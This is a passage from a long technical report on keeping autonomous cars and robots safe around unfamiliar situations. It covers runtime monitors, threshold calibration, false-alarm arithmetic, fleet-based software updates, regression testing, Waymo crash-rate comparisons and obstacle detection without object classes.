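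Other rules use a square, □, to mean "always", and for these the monitor takes the smallest value in the interval. It also takes the smaller value when "and" joins two conditions, and the larger value when "or" joins them.

All this assumes that the monitor has a number to check, but for a condition such as "the robot is holding the object" there may be no sensor reading. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace the reading with a distance between embeddings. An engineer supplies reference pictures, and the condition holds while the current camera image is close enough to one of them. In their example, the reference pictures show an object the robot has not grasped, and the rule requires the scene always to resemble them. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold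 is 0.409, so the rule fails at the fourth step, when the robot grasps the object.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on five recordings of real robot arms doing tasks in several phases. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events found and is 1 for a perfect monitor. Their monitor scored 0.813 on average and got the order of the phases right in four of the recordings. A small vision-language model from 2024 that answered questions about the same images scored 0.390, which is weak evidence about how current models would do. The monitor's advantage was much smaller in simulated tasks, where it scored 0.817 and a method that learns only what successful runs look like, and needs no reference pictures, scored 0.790.

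The method needs reference pictures, which limits its ability to detect unforeseen situations. An engineer who wants an alarm for a fallen load has to think of fallen loads first and supply pictures of them. A rule can avoid this by requiring scenes to stay close to ordinary ones, but such a rule is again a novelty score.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these monitors needs a threshold, and conformal calibration is a popular way to choose it. Developers collect scores from n successful runs and sort them. If they can accept false alarms in a share α of successful runs, they set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

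With 99 good runs and α at 5 per cent, k is 95. A new good run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. A tighter bound requires more runs, with at least 999 needed for 0.1 per cent.

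The bound applies only to false alarms on familiar data and does not guarantee that the monitor will detect anything new. A monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy the same bound, but it would flag only about 5 per cent of dangerous unfamiliar situations.

Developers can also calibrate a monitor to miss fewer events. When Kapoor and colleagues did so in a simple simulated driving task, the monitor found 93 per cent of events, up from 83 per cent, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. However, the calibration recordings already contained these kinds of events, such as the vehicle reaching a marked corner.

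*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid guarantee can still leave much uncovered. It describes a monitor designed to keep working when the specification changes, since a maker may revise its rules after an incident. A network looks at images and estimates the margins by which basic conditions are met or missed, for example that the space ahead was clear throughout the last few steps. Calibration then determines how far to lower the estimates so that, with 90 per cent probability, none is too optimistic. Any rule that joins the basic conditions by "and" or "or" takes the smallest or largest of the lowered estimates, so its own margin is cautious too. The maker can change such a rule without retraining the network, but would have to retrain it for a rule about water depth if the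 network had never learned to estimate depth.

They tested the monitor on 567 traffic scenes of 8.8 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, redrawn as small overhead pictures. The bound held at least 90 per cent of the time for every rule, as guaranteed. One rule that they label safety-critical was satisfied at 96 per cent of moments. The monitor certified 85 per cent of all moments as safe under this rule, and 98.5 per cent of those certificates were correct. But it also certified as safe 31.9 per cent of the moments when the rule was broken. This is consistent with the 90 per cent guarantee because such moments are rare.

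A stricter calibration, which must hold at every moment of a scene rather than at one random moment, removed the false certificates in this test but cut the certified share from 85 to 52 per cent. An operator would have to decide what the car should do during the other 48 per cent.

All these figures come from test scenes that resemble the calibration scenes, but unfamiliar situations by definition do not. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether deliberately altered scenes can make failure detectors for robots more reliable when conditions differ from those used in calibration. This may widen the range of familiar conditions, but engineers still choose the alterations.

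### Checking the plan and switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also check what the car is about to do rather than whether its situation is unfamiliar. Tsai and Hariri (2026) use three common safety rules in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. The car must keep a minimum distance from any possible collision, a minimum time to collision, and a minimum margin from the edge of the road. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres a second has 2 seconds.

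The monitor predicts the result of the planned command several steps ahead and applies a simple switch:

u = u_plan if every predicted step satisfies the rules; otherwise u = u_safe

The command u_safe comes from a simple controller that, for example, stays in lane and slows down. Engineers call this design Simplex. It is attractive because the complex planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, which are small enough to verify.

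The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Tsai and Hariri ran 108 driving simulations for each method, using faulty route commands that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of its travel budget. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the completion rate stayed at 44 per cent because the alarms often came too late. A monitor that looked ahead detected 59 per cent and raised the completion rate to 73 per cent.

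A standard Simplex monitor with rules only about collisions and road edges detected none of the faults, because the faulty commands were safe to drive. Such a monitor responds only when a written rule is broken, though the rules can be very general. A rule requiring a minimum distance from every solid object would have kept Waymo's car away from the pole in Phoenix, regardless of the pole's damage score. But if the monitor had used the same damage score to decide what counts as an obstacle, it would have had the same error.

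Monitors therefore need information that does not depend on the software they check. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a car with several different perception models, a monitor that compares their results, and a simpler backup without machine learning. The backup groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules of size and shape, so a rectangle counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

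They tried part of this design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. The car drove towards a box with a poster of a car on it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model found only a few scattered points and assigned no class. When the box entered the area the car needed for braking, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote, but with only two models, the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not identify which. The tests were demonstrations with no error rates, and they did not include the switch to the backup perception.

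### Unfamiliar scenes that are harmless and familiar ones that are dangerous

Critics of novelty monitors point out that unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of danger, and the incidents in the earlier sections support this. Utility poles are familiar, so a novelty score would probably have been low in the Phoenix alley. In San Antonio, the software had already detected the flood, so another alarm would have helped only if it had made the vehicle stop.

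The Tempe crash is a better case for monitoring, though the useful signal was the software's changing classification of the woman. Dario and colleagues list monitors that check for such changes, and one might have raised an alarm well before the impact. Uber would also have had to program the car to brake in response.

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model made an error on 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. Three monitors checked the aircraft's position and attitude, basic properties of the image such as brightness, and the model's internal features. Together they caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected images that the model had handled correctly, which made up 31 per cent of all images.

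A second test used images with added faults. When the fault was a little random noise, the image-property monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of the images. It caught every error, but the model had been right on two thirds of the images the monitor rejected. The monitor was deliberately simple, and better novelty scores exist. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

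*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for robot arms that requires two different signs of trouble to predict a failure. The arms run software that learns to handle objects by imitating human demonstrations. The first sign is novelty, which the monitor scores with two neural networks. One has random, fixed settings, and the other learns to copy its outputs on successful runs. The second network copies well in familiar scenes and poorly in new ones, so the score is the distance between the two outputs.

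The second score measures whether the robot has a clear plan. The software generates many possible next movements for the same scene and calculates their entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy is high if the movements scatter in all directions, but low if they fall into two tight groups, as when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. A simple measure of spread can be high in both cases, because the two groups can lie far apart.

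The monitor raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so a robot that meets a new object but has a clear plan can carry on. False alarms can be no more frequent than with either score alone, so the conformal bound still applies. In five simulated and real settings, Römer and colleagues report more accurate and earlier warnings than previous methods gave. However, a robot with a clear but wrong plan in an unfamiliar scene pushes only one score over its threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm in what may be the most dangerous case.

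### Why most alarms would be false

Because dangerous novelties are rare, most alarms from even a very good monitor can be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scene in 100,000 contains a dangerous novelty, and that the monitor detects 95 per cent of these and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of all other scenes. Over 10 million scenes, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
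| Dangerous novelty | 95 | 5 |
| Any other scene | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the share of dangerous scenes, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Perfect detection would hardly change the result, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 scenes. If each scene lasts a second, the monitor in the example gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving. A taxi that stopped at every false alarm would be useless, and other drivers might run into it.

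The error rates from photographs do not show whether real monitors can do better, because they are measured per pixel. At a rate of 0.06 per cent, an image of two million pixels would still have about 1,200 wrongly flagged pixels, and a cluster of them could look like an object. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that judging each pixel separately produces many false positives, with high uncertainty at the edges of objects.

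Frequent false alarms also tempt engineers to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did with its one-second delay before emergency braking.

### Making false alarms rarer and cheaper

Supporters of monitoring reply that no sensible designer would stop the car at every alarm. The car could instead respond only after alarms in several consecutive frames. If false alarms in the example were independent from frame to frame, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and nearly all the remaining alarms would be real. The monitor would still detect about 86 per cent of the novelties.

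But false alarms are rarely independent. An odd shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame will usually still be there in the next. Requiring several frames therefore filters out flickering errors but does little about a harmless object that looks strange from every angle. If each false alarm had a 90 per cent chance of repeating, 0.081 per cent of ordinary scenes would still produce three in a row, and about 99 per cent of alarms would still be false. Waiting for the third frame also adds a delay of 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 40 mph covers about 3.6 metres.

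Many alarms are false, so a graded response is meant to do little harm each time. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and C the harm or inconvenience that the response causes each time. The response is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than C. If 1 per cent of alarms are real, B has to be more than 100 times C. Easing off the accelerator for a second should easily meet this condition, but emergency braking on a busy motorway may not.

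The car can start with the mild response and respond more strongly if the alarm persists or the object comes closer. Aslam and colleagues plan several stages, from excluding one faulty perception model to driving under restrictions and finally stopping. A designer could also set the car's speed according to the level of trust that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance compute for their obstacle detector. A mild response gives the car more time, but that helps only if a better response follows, as the car that slowed down for the flood in San Antonio showed.

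The most effective way to reduce false alarms may be to ignore unfamiliar objects far from the car's path. De Martino and colleagues measured the same detector twice on the same photographs. It wrongly flagged 1.81 per cent of ordinary pixels when they counted only the road area, and 70.49 per cent when they counted the whole image, including buildings and sky. Published rankings usually give road-only figures, which makes sense if the car can also restrict its monitor to the road.

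Aslam and colleagues compare perception models only within the Safe Zone, an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. The poster in the car park triggered no alarm until it entered this zone.

However, a relevance filter depends on correct predictions. A filter that used the predictions of Uber's software in Tempe would have classified the woman as irrelevant until very late. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is also outside the road area until the last moment. Designers can enlarge the zone to allow for such errors, but a larger zone causes more false alarms.

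An alarm can also be useful after the drive. In their other test, Aslam and colleagues had a person lie on the ground in front of the Volkswagen. The novelty monitor raised an alarm because the training data contained no pedestrians in that position, and the car made an emergency stop and recorded the scene. The team retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor did not raise an alarm or trigger an emergency stop. This change is an improvement only if the ordinary driving software now brakes for the person, and the paper does not report whether it did.

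## The case for learning from the fleet and repairing by update

Aslam and colleagues retrained one car's perception model, but a taxi company can install a retrained model in thousands of cars. A human driver who misjudges a towed pickup may drive more carefully afterwards, but other drivers learn nothing from it.

A fleet also encounters rare situations far more often than any one person does. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo equates this to over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles each. If some odd load appeared on the road once in 5 million miles, about five drivers in six would never encounter one, while Waymo's cars would have done so about 54 times. If the first encounter led to a sound repair, the cars would be ready for the other 53.

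Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that manufacturers used to be nearly finished with a car's development once they had built it. An automated car needs continuous improvement because new traffic signs and rules appear and engineers keep finding errors. The manufacturer then depends on its ability to quickly and reliably fix the problems that incidents reveal.

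### Recording and sorting events

Waymo has published little about how it developed the repair after the collisions with the angled pickup in Phoenix. Its general descriptions of its process, together with ordinary engineering practice, show how such work would go.

Sensors produce far more data than engineers can examine, so the car needs triggers, which are conditions that make it save a recording and send it to the company. Contact with another object is an obvious trigger. Others can include hard braking, a request for help from remote staff, or a prediction that stays wrong for several seconds.

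Engineers cannot directly measure some of the quantities they would like to monitor, such as the number of pedestrians a car fails to detect. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect indicators, such as the perception model's estimated uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. They mention that Zoox, another robotaxi company, has described a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the vehicle's hardware and software. They know of no public account of how companies choose their indicators.

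Triggers also limit what a company can learn from its fleet. For example, a car that gives a pole too low a damage score but happens to pass it safely does not set off a trigger. People can fill some of these gaps by reporting concerns. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, say that Waymo's field safety programme also collects concerns from employees, riders, suppliers and the public.

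Engineers then have to decide which events to work on first. A simple estimate of the risk is

risk per mile = encounters per mile × chance of harm per encounter × severity of the harm

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's account of its release process, describes a similar assessment, which combines the probability of each hazard with its worst plausible severity. The worst plausible severity matters because the actual damage can understate the danger. The collisions with the pickup hurt nobody, but the same error could have caused serious injuries at a higher speed with a passenger on board.

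Engineers can estimate the number of encounters by searching old recordings. They might look for every object that moved for two seconds in a direction at least 20 degrees away from the one it faced. They could also look for scenes whose embeddings are close to the original recording's. The search also supplies more examples for training. If it finds none, the engineers have only one tow truck to train on, and their repair may work only for that truck.

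### From a recording to new software

The recording already contains the right answer for a prediction error, because it shows where the pickup went. A perception error usually takes more work, because people have to label the objects before engineers can retrain the model. Engineers may also change a rule or a cost function by hand. Marko and colleagues add that engineers must find out which vehicle variants have the fault and whether the change affects related functions.

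The quickest test is to replay old recordings through the new software. According to Webb, Smith and colleagues, Waymo's developers can run such replays themselves on a very large scale. But the other drivers in a recording cannot react to what the new software does. If it brakes earlier than the old software did, a real driver behind would brake too, while the recorded one drives into the back of the simulated car. The simulation therefore needs a model of how other people would respond, and Webb, Smith and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about that.

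Engineers can also vary the event by changing the angle of the towed pickup, setting the scene at night or adding a cyclist alongside. Some now generate such scenes with learned world models. These variations show whether the repair works beyond the original case, but they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate encounters.

Waymo combines replay with road tests in which the new software drives and a human operator can take over. When the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. Webb, Smith and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the software controls a real car in real traffic nearly all the time. But it is much slower than replay.

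### Running the new software silently

A company can also run the new software in its working fleet without letting it drive. The old software controls the car while the new software receives the same live sensor data and computes its own plan. The car records the moments when the two plans differ substantially, and engineers examine which one was right. If a person is driving, engineers can compare the new software's plan with what the driver did. Tesla calls its version shadow mode.

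When the new software runs silently alongside the old, it might plan to stop for an angled pickup ahead while the old software plans to stay in its lane. That difference would show engineers that the repair affects a truck they did not select. Silent running would also reveal new errors, such as a plan to brake for an ordinary trailer on a bend. The car does not act on the new software's plans, so they pose no risk to anyone outside the car.

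Silent running works better for perception and prediction than for planning. Whether an object is a pickup, and where it goes in the next second, hardly depends on which software is in control. But if the new software would have slowed down, the car would soon have been somewhere else, and everything it recorded after that results from the old software's driving. The recording can therefore show that the new plan starts differently, but it can't show whether the plan would have ended well.

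### Track tests and the decision to release

On a closed course, staff can tow a real pickup at an angle in front of a test car. Track tests also show whether the simulator is accurate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through simulated conflicts and compares the results with track results from the same software. If the real car needs a longer distance to stop than the simulated one, passing the simulated tests is weak evidence that the release would avoid a real collision.

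Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge a candidate release. One compares the release's predicted collision rate with the rates of human drivers and earlier releases. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, and stops that block the road. For severe crashes, Waymo considers how often its engineers still discover new kinds of dangerous scenarios, which is at least an indirect measure of what they have not yet found. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet combine all these risks into one number, so managers have to weigh the criteria together.

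Waymo's published criteria leave out its targets, so an outsider learns what the company measures but not what result would stop a release. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) criticised the lack of published release documents. Aurora and Gatik, two developers of driverless trucks, have described how they structure their safety cases. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

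For a single hazard, a numerical rule is possible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states it as follows: accept the system if

E[H] < A

with confidence 1 − α, where E[H] is the expected harm per mile or hour and A is the acceptable amount. The paper discusses estimating the harm in stages, and it describes a method that feeds data recorded by earlier generations of a system into the current software.

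Suppose that angled loads appear at most once in 5 million miles, and that the logs contain 50 independent encounters. If the new software passes replays of all 50, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing in such an encounter is below about 6 per cent. The software should then hit an angled load less than once in 83 million miles. If the estimate of how often the loads appear also has 95 per cent confidence, this collision rate has at least 90 per cent confidence. To show the same rate with 90 per cent confidence by driving, the company would need about 190 million miles without such a collision.

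This is a large saving, and the company gets the result before the release. But the calculation depends on realistic replays, and the paper warns that overlooked dependencies can invalidate such estimates. If most recorded loads appeared by day and most future ones at night, the 6 per cent would be too optimistic.

### Restrictions, map changes, hotfixes and scheduled releases

Besides releasing new software on the normal schedule, companies can make repairs by restricting where the cars drive, correcting the map, or issuing a hotfix, a small software change made outside that schedule. The times below are rough estimates because operators rarely publish the actual figures.

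| Repair | Time needed | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operating restriction | Hours | Exposure to a danger tied to a known place, time or kind of weather |
| Map change | Hours to days | A wrong or missing feature at a known location |
| Hotfix | Days to weeks | One narrow fault in the software |
| Scheduled release | Weeks to months | Broad faults, including those that require a retrained model |

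Marko and colleagues recommend that the cars stop using the faulty function, or use it only where an error would do little harm, while engineers repair the software. Waymo did roughly this after the flood in San Antonio, but for the angled pickup, the only restriction available would have been to suspend the service.

A map change also leaves the software's fault in place, and after the collision with the pole Waymo made both kinds of repair.

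Engineers change little in a hotfix, so they have less to recheck, but they are in a hurry. A scheduled release gives them more time but usually contains many more changes, any of which may interfere with the repair.

### Testing for regressions without a full specification

A regression is behaviour that was right before an update and is wrong after it. In most software, engineers look for regressions by rerunning old tests and comparing each result with the specified one. Driving has no complete specification, so engineers working on autonomous vehicles need something else to compare results with.

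*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes first checking a system against fixed rules, which prohibit behaviour that is wrong in any circumstances. A system that breaks one would fail without further evaluation. If it breaks none, engineers would assess how likely and how severe its failures are and decide whether the risk is tolerable. The fixed rules are clear, but they cover only behaviour that somebody has thought to prohibit.

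The previous release is a convenient standard for comparison because it produces a result for every recording. But the comparison cannot show which release is better. A repair is supposed to change the car's behaviour, so engineers have to sort the intended differences from the harmful ones.

Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo rates the software as better than, equal to or worse than this reference driver in each simulated scenario, and grades scenarios in groups. Suppose that, in a group of 100 scenarios, the new software avoids five collisions that the reference driver would have had but causes three that the driver would have avoided. The net result is two fewer collisions than the reference driver would have had. If all three new collisions involve towed vehicles, that total conceals a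 regression. Waymo also reviews individual events, which may reveal the regression.

### How to choose tests after a change

Running every test after every change takes a long time, especially if a fleet contains several vehicle models. Waymo, for example, added the Hyundai Ioniq 5 to its existing cars in 2026 and began driving it autonomously with a specialist on board. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) investigates which tests to run first and which to skip.

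The 224 tests simulated driver assistance, not a driverless car. They combined seven vehicle types, from a city car to a pickup truck, with up to 22 road scenarios. One function had to keep the car at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and the other had to keep it within 1 metre of the lane centre. Before the updates, the car passed every test.

For each test, a method called CRISP records the margin by which the old software passed. If a test requires a car to stay at least 20 metres from the vehicle ahead and the car comes no closer than 25, the margin is 5 metres. After an update, engineers rerun the tests in order of margin, starting with the smallest, on the theory that the narrowest passes are the most likely to become failures.

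Bombarda and colleagues tried this on five updates, each of which made between 7 and 46 tests fail. One update cut the available braking force to 10 per cent, and another cut the steering in the same way. On average, a failing test came 26th in CRISP's order, 37th with an existing method that looks for abrupt jumps in the signals, and 57th in random order. But the existing method found the first failure sooner, after 1.6 tests on average compared with 3.0 for CRISP, so it would have been the better choice for a team that stops a release at the first failure.

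CRISP can also skip tests. For each road scenario s, it calculates the spread of the margins across the seven vehicle types:

Δ(s) = largest margin − smallest margin

If the spread is no larger than a chosen threshold, only the vehicle with the smallest margin repeats the test, and its result counts for all seven. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the spread was 0.94, so with a threshold of 5, only the pickup truck had to repeat the test.

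With the highest thresholds, this saved 26 to 30 per cent of the simulation time. The share of failing tests that it missed varied widely:

| Update | Failing tests | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking force cut to 10 per cent | 46 of 133 | 15 per cent |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 4 per cent |
| Steering cut to 10 per cent | 33 of 91 | 18 per cent |
| Controller plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 68 per cent |
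| Weaker response to bends ahead | 7 of 91 | 0 per cent |

A lower threshold saved time on the two distance-keeping updates without missing any failures, but no lower threshold did this for lane keeping in general. The planning change affected the vehicles so differently that one vehicle could not stand in for the others. An engineer would have to know this before choosing the threshold, and learning it may require running the tests that the method skips. Bombarda and colleagues also report puzzling run times, with 59 hours for the full set of tests but only about 15 and 9.5 hours for its two parts.

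The study tests the idea under favourable conditions, because two numbers define correct behaviour and most of the updates are crude. In a driverless car, a wide margin can be misleading. If a parked car had kept Waymo's taxi away from a pole, the taxi would have passed the test by a wide margin, and CRISP would have run that test near the end.

### Crash rates and rare situations

The strongest evidence that fleet learning works may be the crash record of Waymo, which has practised it for years. The company's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

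| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 per cent |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. For the human rate, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported to police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 per cent instead of 82.

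This is the company's own analysis, but its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. The analysis does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. These weaknesses could change the size of the advantage, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it, since by its figures there were about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

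The comparison does not isolate the effect of updates, since Waymo's cars also have better sensors than people and never drive drunk. It is even less informative about rare situations. The collisions with the towed pickup and the pole led to recalls but, as far as is known, injured nobody, so they do not add to the injury rate. The flood in San Antonio is not counted because the comparison does not cover that city.

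Even a rare situation that injures people can be hard to detect in an average crash rate. If one such situation caused an extra injury crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82 to 80 per cent. Dividing crashes by type helps only a little. It shows that Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, but no category is narrow enough to single out crashes involving towed loads or floods.

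A bad update is also slow to show up in the average, because Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases. Separating them by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, and even the pooled miles are too few to compare deaths separately. If a new release had driven 20 million miles, about 13 injury crashes would be expected. A regression that caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles would add two, which is well within the chance variation of about four. Waymo says it judges new software by its release criteria and later uses the crash comparison to check whether those criteria were sound.

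## The case for models that handle objects they were never taught

Fleet learning starts with a car making a mistake. Engineers who work on more general models want the first car to respond correctly, and they point out that people do this routinely. A driver who finds a strange machine in the lane goes around it without knowing what it is. The driver only needs to see where it is, how big it is and whether it is moving, and a car's sensors can measure all of this for an object that has no label.

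Labels also contributed to two of the crashes described earlier. In Tempe, Uber's software located the woman in good time but discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. In the Phoenix alley, the software accepted a path blocked by a solid pole because the pole had a low damage score. A car that kept out of occupied space might have avoided both collisions without a ban on alleys or an earlier crash to learn from.

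### Detecting obstacles without classes

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that something solid fills each one. Every sensor reading updates the odds, which are the probability p divided by 1 − p:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if empty)

Suppose a cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, so its odds are 1, and a lidar return is 7/3 times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. Three independent returns raise the odds to about 12.7 and the probability to 0.93.

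Each cell in the invented grid below is a metre wide. The car is two cells wide and is driving along columns B and C towards a sofa.

| Distance ahead | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 20 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sofa fills two cells and hides the two behind it, which stay at 0.50. If the planner can only route the car through cells below 0.10, the car has to stop or move over to columns A and B, and the software doesn't need to identify the sofa to do either.

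Many occupancy models do use classes, however, because developers train them on cells that people have labelled as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *LOC* (2025) shows that such a model can assign an unknown object's cells to a class it knows or mark them as free. The second error is worse because the planner then treats the object as open road.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, avoids human labels altogether. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waabi model that learns from raw recordings. When a lidar beam hits something, the space between the sensor and the hit must be empty, and a short stretch behind the hit counts as occupied. Radar measures how fast things approach or recede, which teaches the model about motion. A forecast based on measured motion might have helped with the angled pickup in Phoenix, whose body and wheels pointed the wrong way.

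The model also has to separate obstacles from the road itself, since both reflect the beam. Software fits a small plane to each patch of ground and calculates the height of every lidar point above it:

e = n · (l − c)

Here l is the point, c is the centre of the patch and n is the direction perpendicular to the plane. A point 30 centimetres above the plane probably belongs to an obstacle, while a point on a ramp has a height near zero because the plane tilts with the ramp. Low objects are hard to detect this way, so a second program estimates depth and surface direction from the camera image. This estimate replaces the lidar result where the lidar is unreliable and the image estimate is better.

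Sykora and colleagues report the best published results for finding road obstacles that the model had no labels for. They tested it partly on *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a collection of lidar recordings with real unexpected objects on the road. Most earlier collections contained only photographs. *DriveOSS* (2026), a newer collection, includes office chairs, clothes racks, backpacks, shopping carts, wooden boards and fallen signs.

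It is harder to recognise that an occupied cell contains something unusual. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, report a score of 65.5 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. Roughly, given one cell from an odd object and one from an ordinary object, the model would rate the odd one as stranger about two times in three. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, found that checking how well a scene fits normal patterns recovers some objects that a class-based detector misses. Such novelty scores matter less if the car avoids all solid objects anyway.

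Robots face the same problem off the road. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares the robot's perception model with two standard ones. All three were trained on 200 street photographs and tested on 1,111 photographs with real obstacles of kinds absent from training. The robot's model marked 35.0 per cent of the obstacle pixels as drivable, compared with 60.2 and 69.4 per cent for the standard models. This is a clear improvement, though the standard models might have done better with more training data. The test used recorded street scenes, so the bicycle did not have to avoid anything. The percentages also measure pixels rather than objects, and a robot may still avoid a box if it detects only two thirds of it.

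### A plastic bag, a rock and a flooded road

Critics object that a car needs to know more than whether space is occupied. A drifting plastic bag and a rock can fill the same cells, but only the rock can wreck the car. Sykora and colleagues distinguish obstacles from occupied surfaces that don't block the path, such as a drivable slope. A bag rises above the road, so their method would still count it as an obstacle. DriveOSS doesn't test whether a model can tell harmless objects from dangerous ones either, because it defines all its odd objects as obstacles.

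How accurately a car must judge an unfamiliar object depends on what it would have to do to avoid it. A low-risk response is justified even when the danger is probably not real, as with a novelty monitor's alarms. Moving into an empty lane adds almost no risk, so the car can treat a bag as a rock. Braking hard in front of a lorry may cause a crash, so the car needs a good estimate of how likely the object is to be solid. Waymo's damage score was presumably meant for such cases, but a wrong score led one of its cars to hit a pole.

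Sykora and colleagues argue that geometry is the more robust basis for handling unfamiliar objects, because models that depend on words often fail on rare ones. A developer could treat everything above the road as solid unless there is strong evidence that it is soft. This would probably cause some unnecessary braking, but it is right to require evidence before the car drives into something.

A flooded road is a harder case because water is flat, so a method that looks for height above the ground may classify it as road. The car in San Antonio did detect the water, and a purely geometric detector might have done worse. Handling unfamiliar hazards therefore requires more than avoiding occupied space.

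### Matching image regions to words

Open-vocabulary perception could supply some of the missing meaning. Its developers train two networks on a huge number of pictures with captions. One network produces an embedding of an image, the other an embedding of a text, and training gives matching pairs similar embeddings. To identify part of a camera image, the software compares its embedding v with the embedding t of each candidate phrase:

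similarity = v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

An image region that shows a mattress might score 0.31 with the label "mattress", 0.24 with "concrete block" and 0.12 with "road". The software picks the label with the highest score. An engineer can add "beehive" to the list of labels by typing the word, without collecting pictures of beehives or retraining the model.

*O3N* (2026), a paper on robot perception, describes how researchers extend text matching from flat images to occupancy grids. They train a 3D model to reproduce the outputs of an existing image model, so each occupied cell gets an embedding that can be compared with text. The grid then contains both the shape of an object and a guess at what it is.

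NVIDIA has published one of the best recent results on connecting driving scenes with language. Its 34-billion-parameter model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 79.2 on LingoQA, a test of how well models answer questions about recorded driving videos. It ranked first of 37 models, 17.0 points ahead of a general model twice its size and 23.2 points ahead of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But answering questions about a scene is easier than finding a rare object in it, so the result is only indirect evidence that models can handle objects they were never taught.

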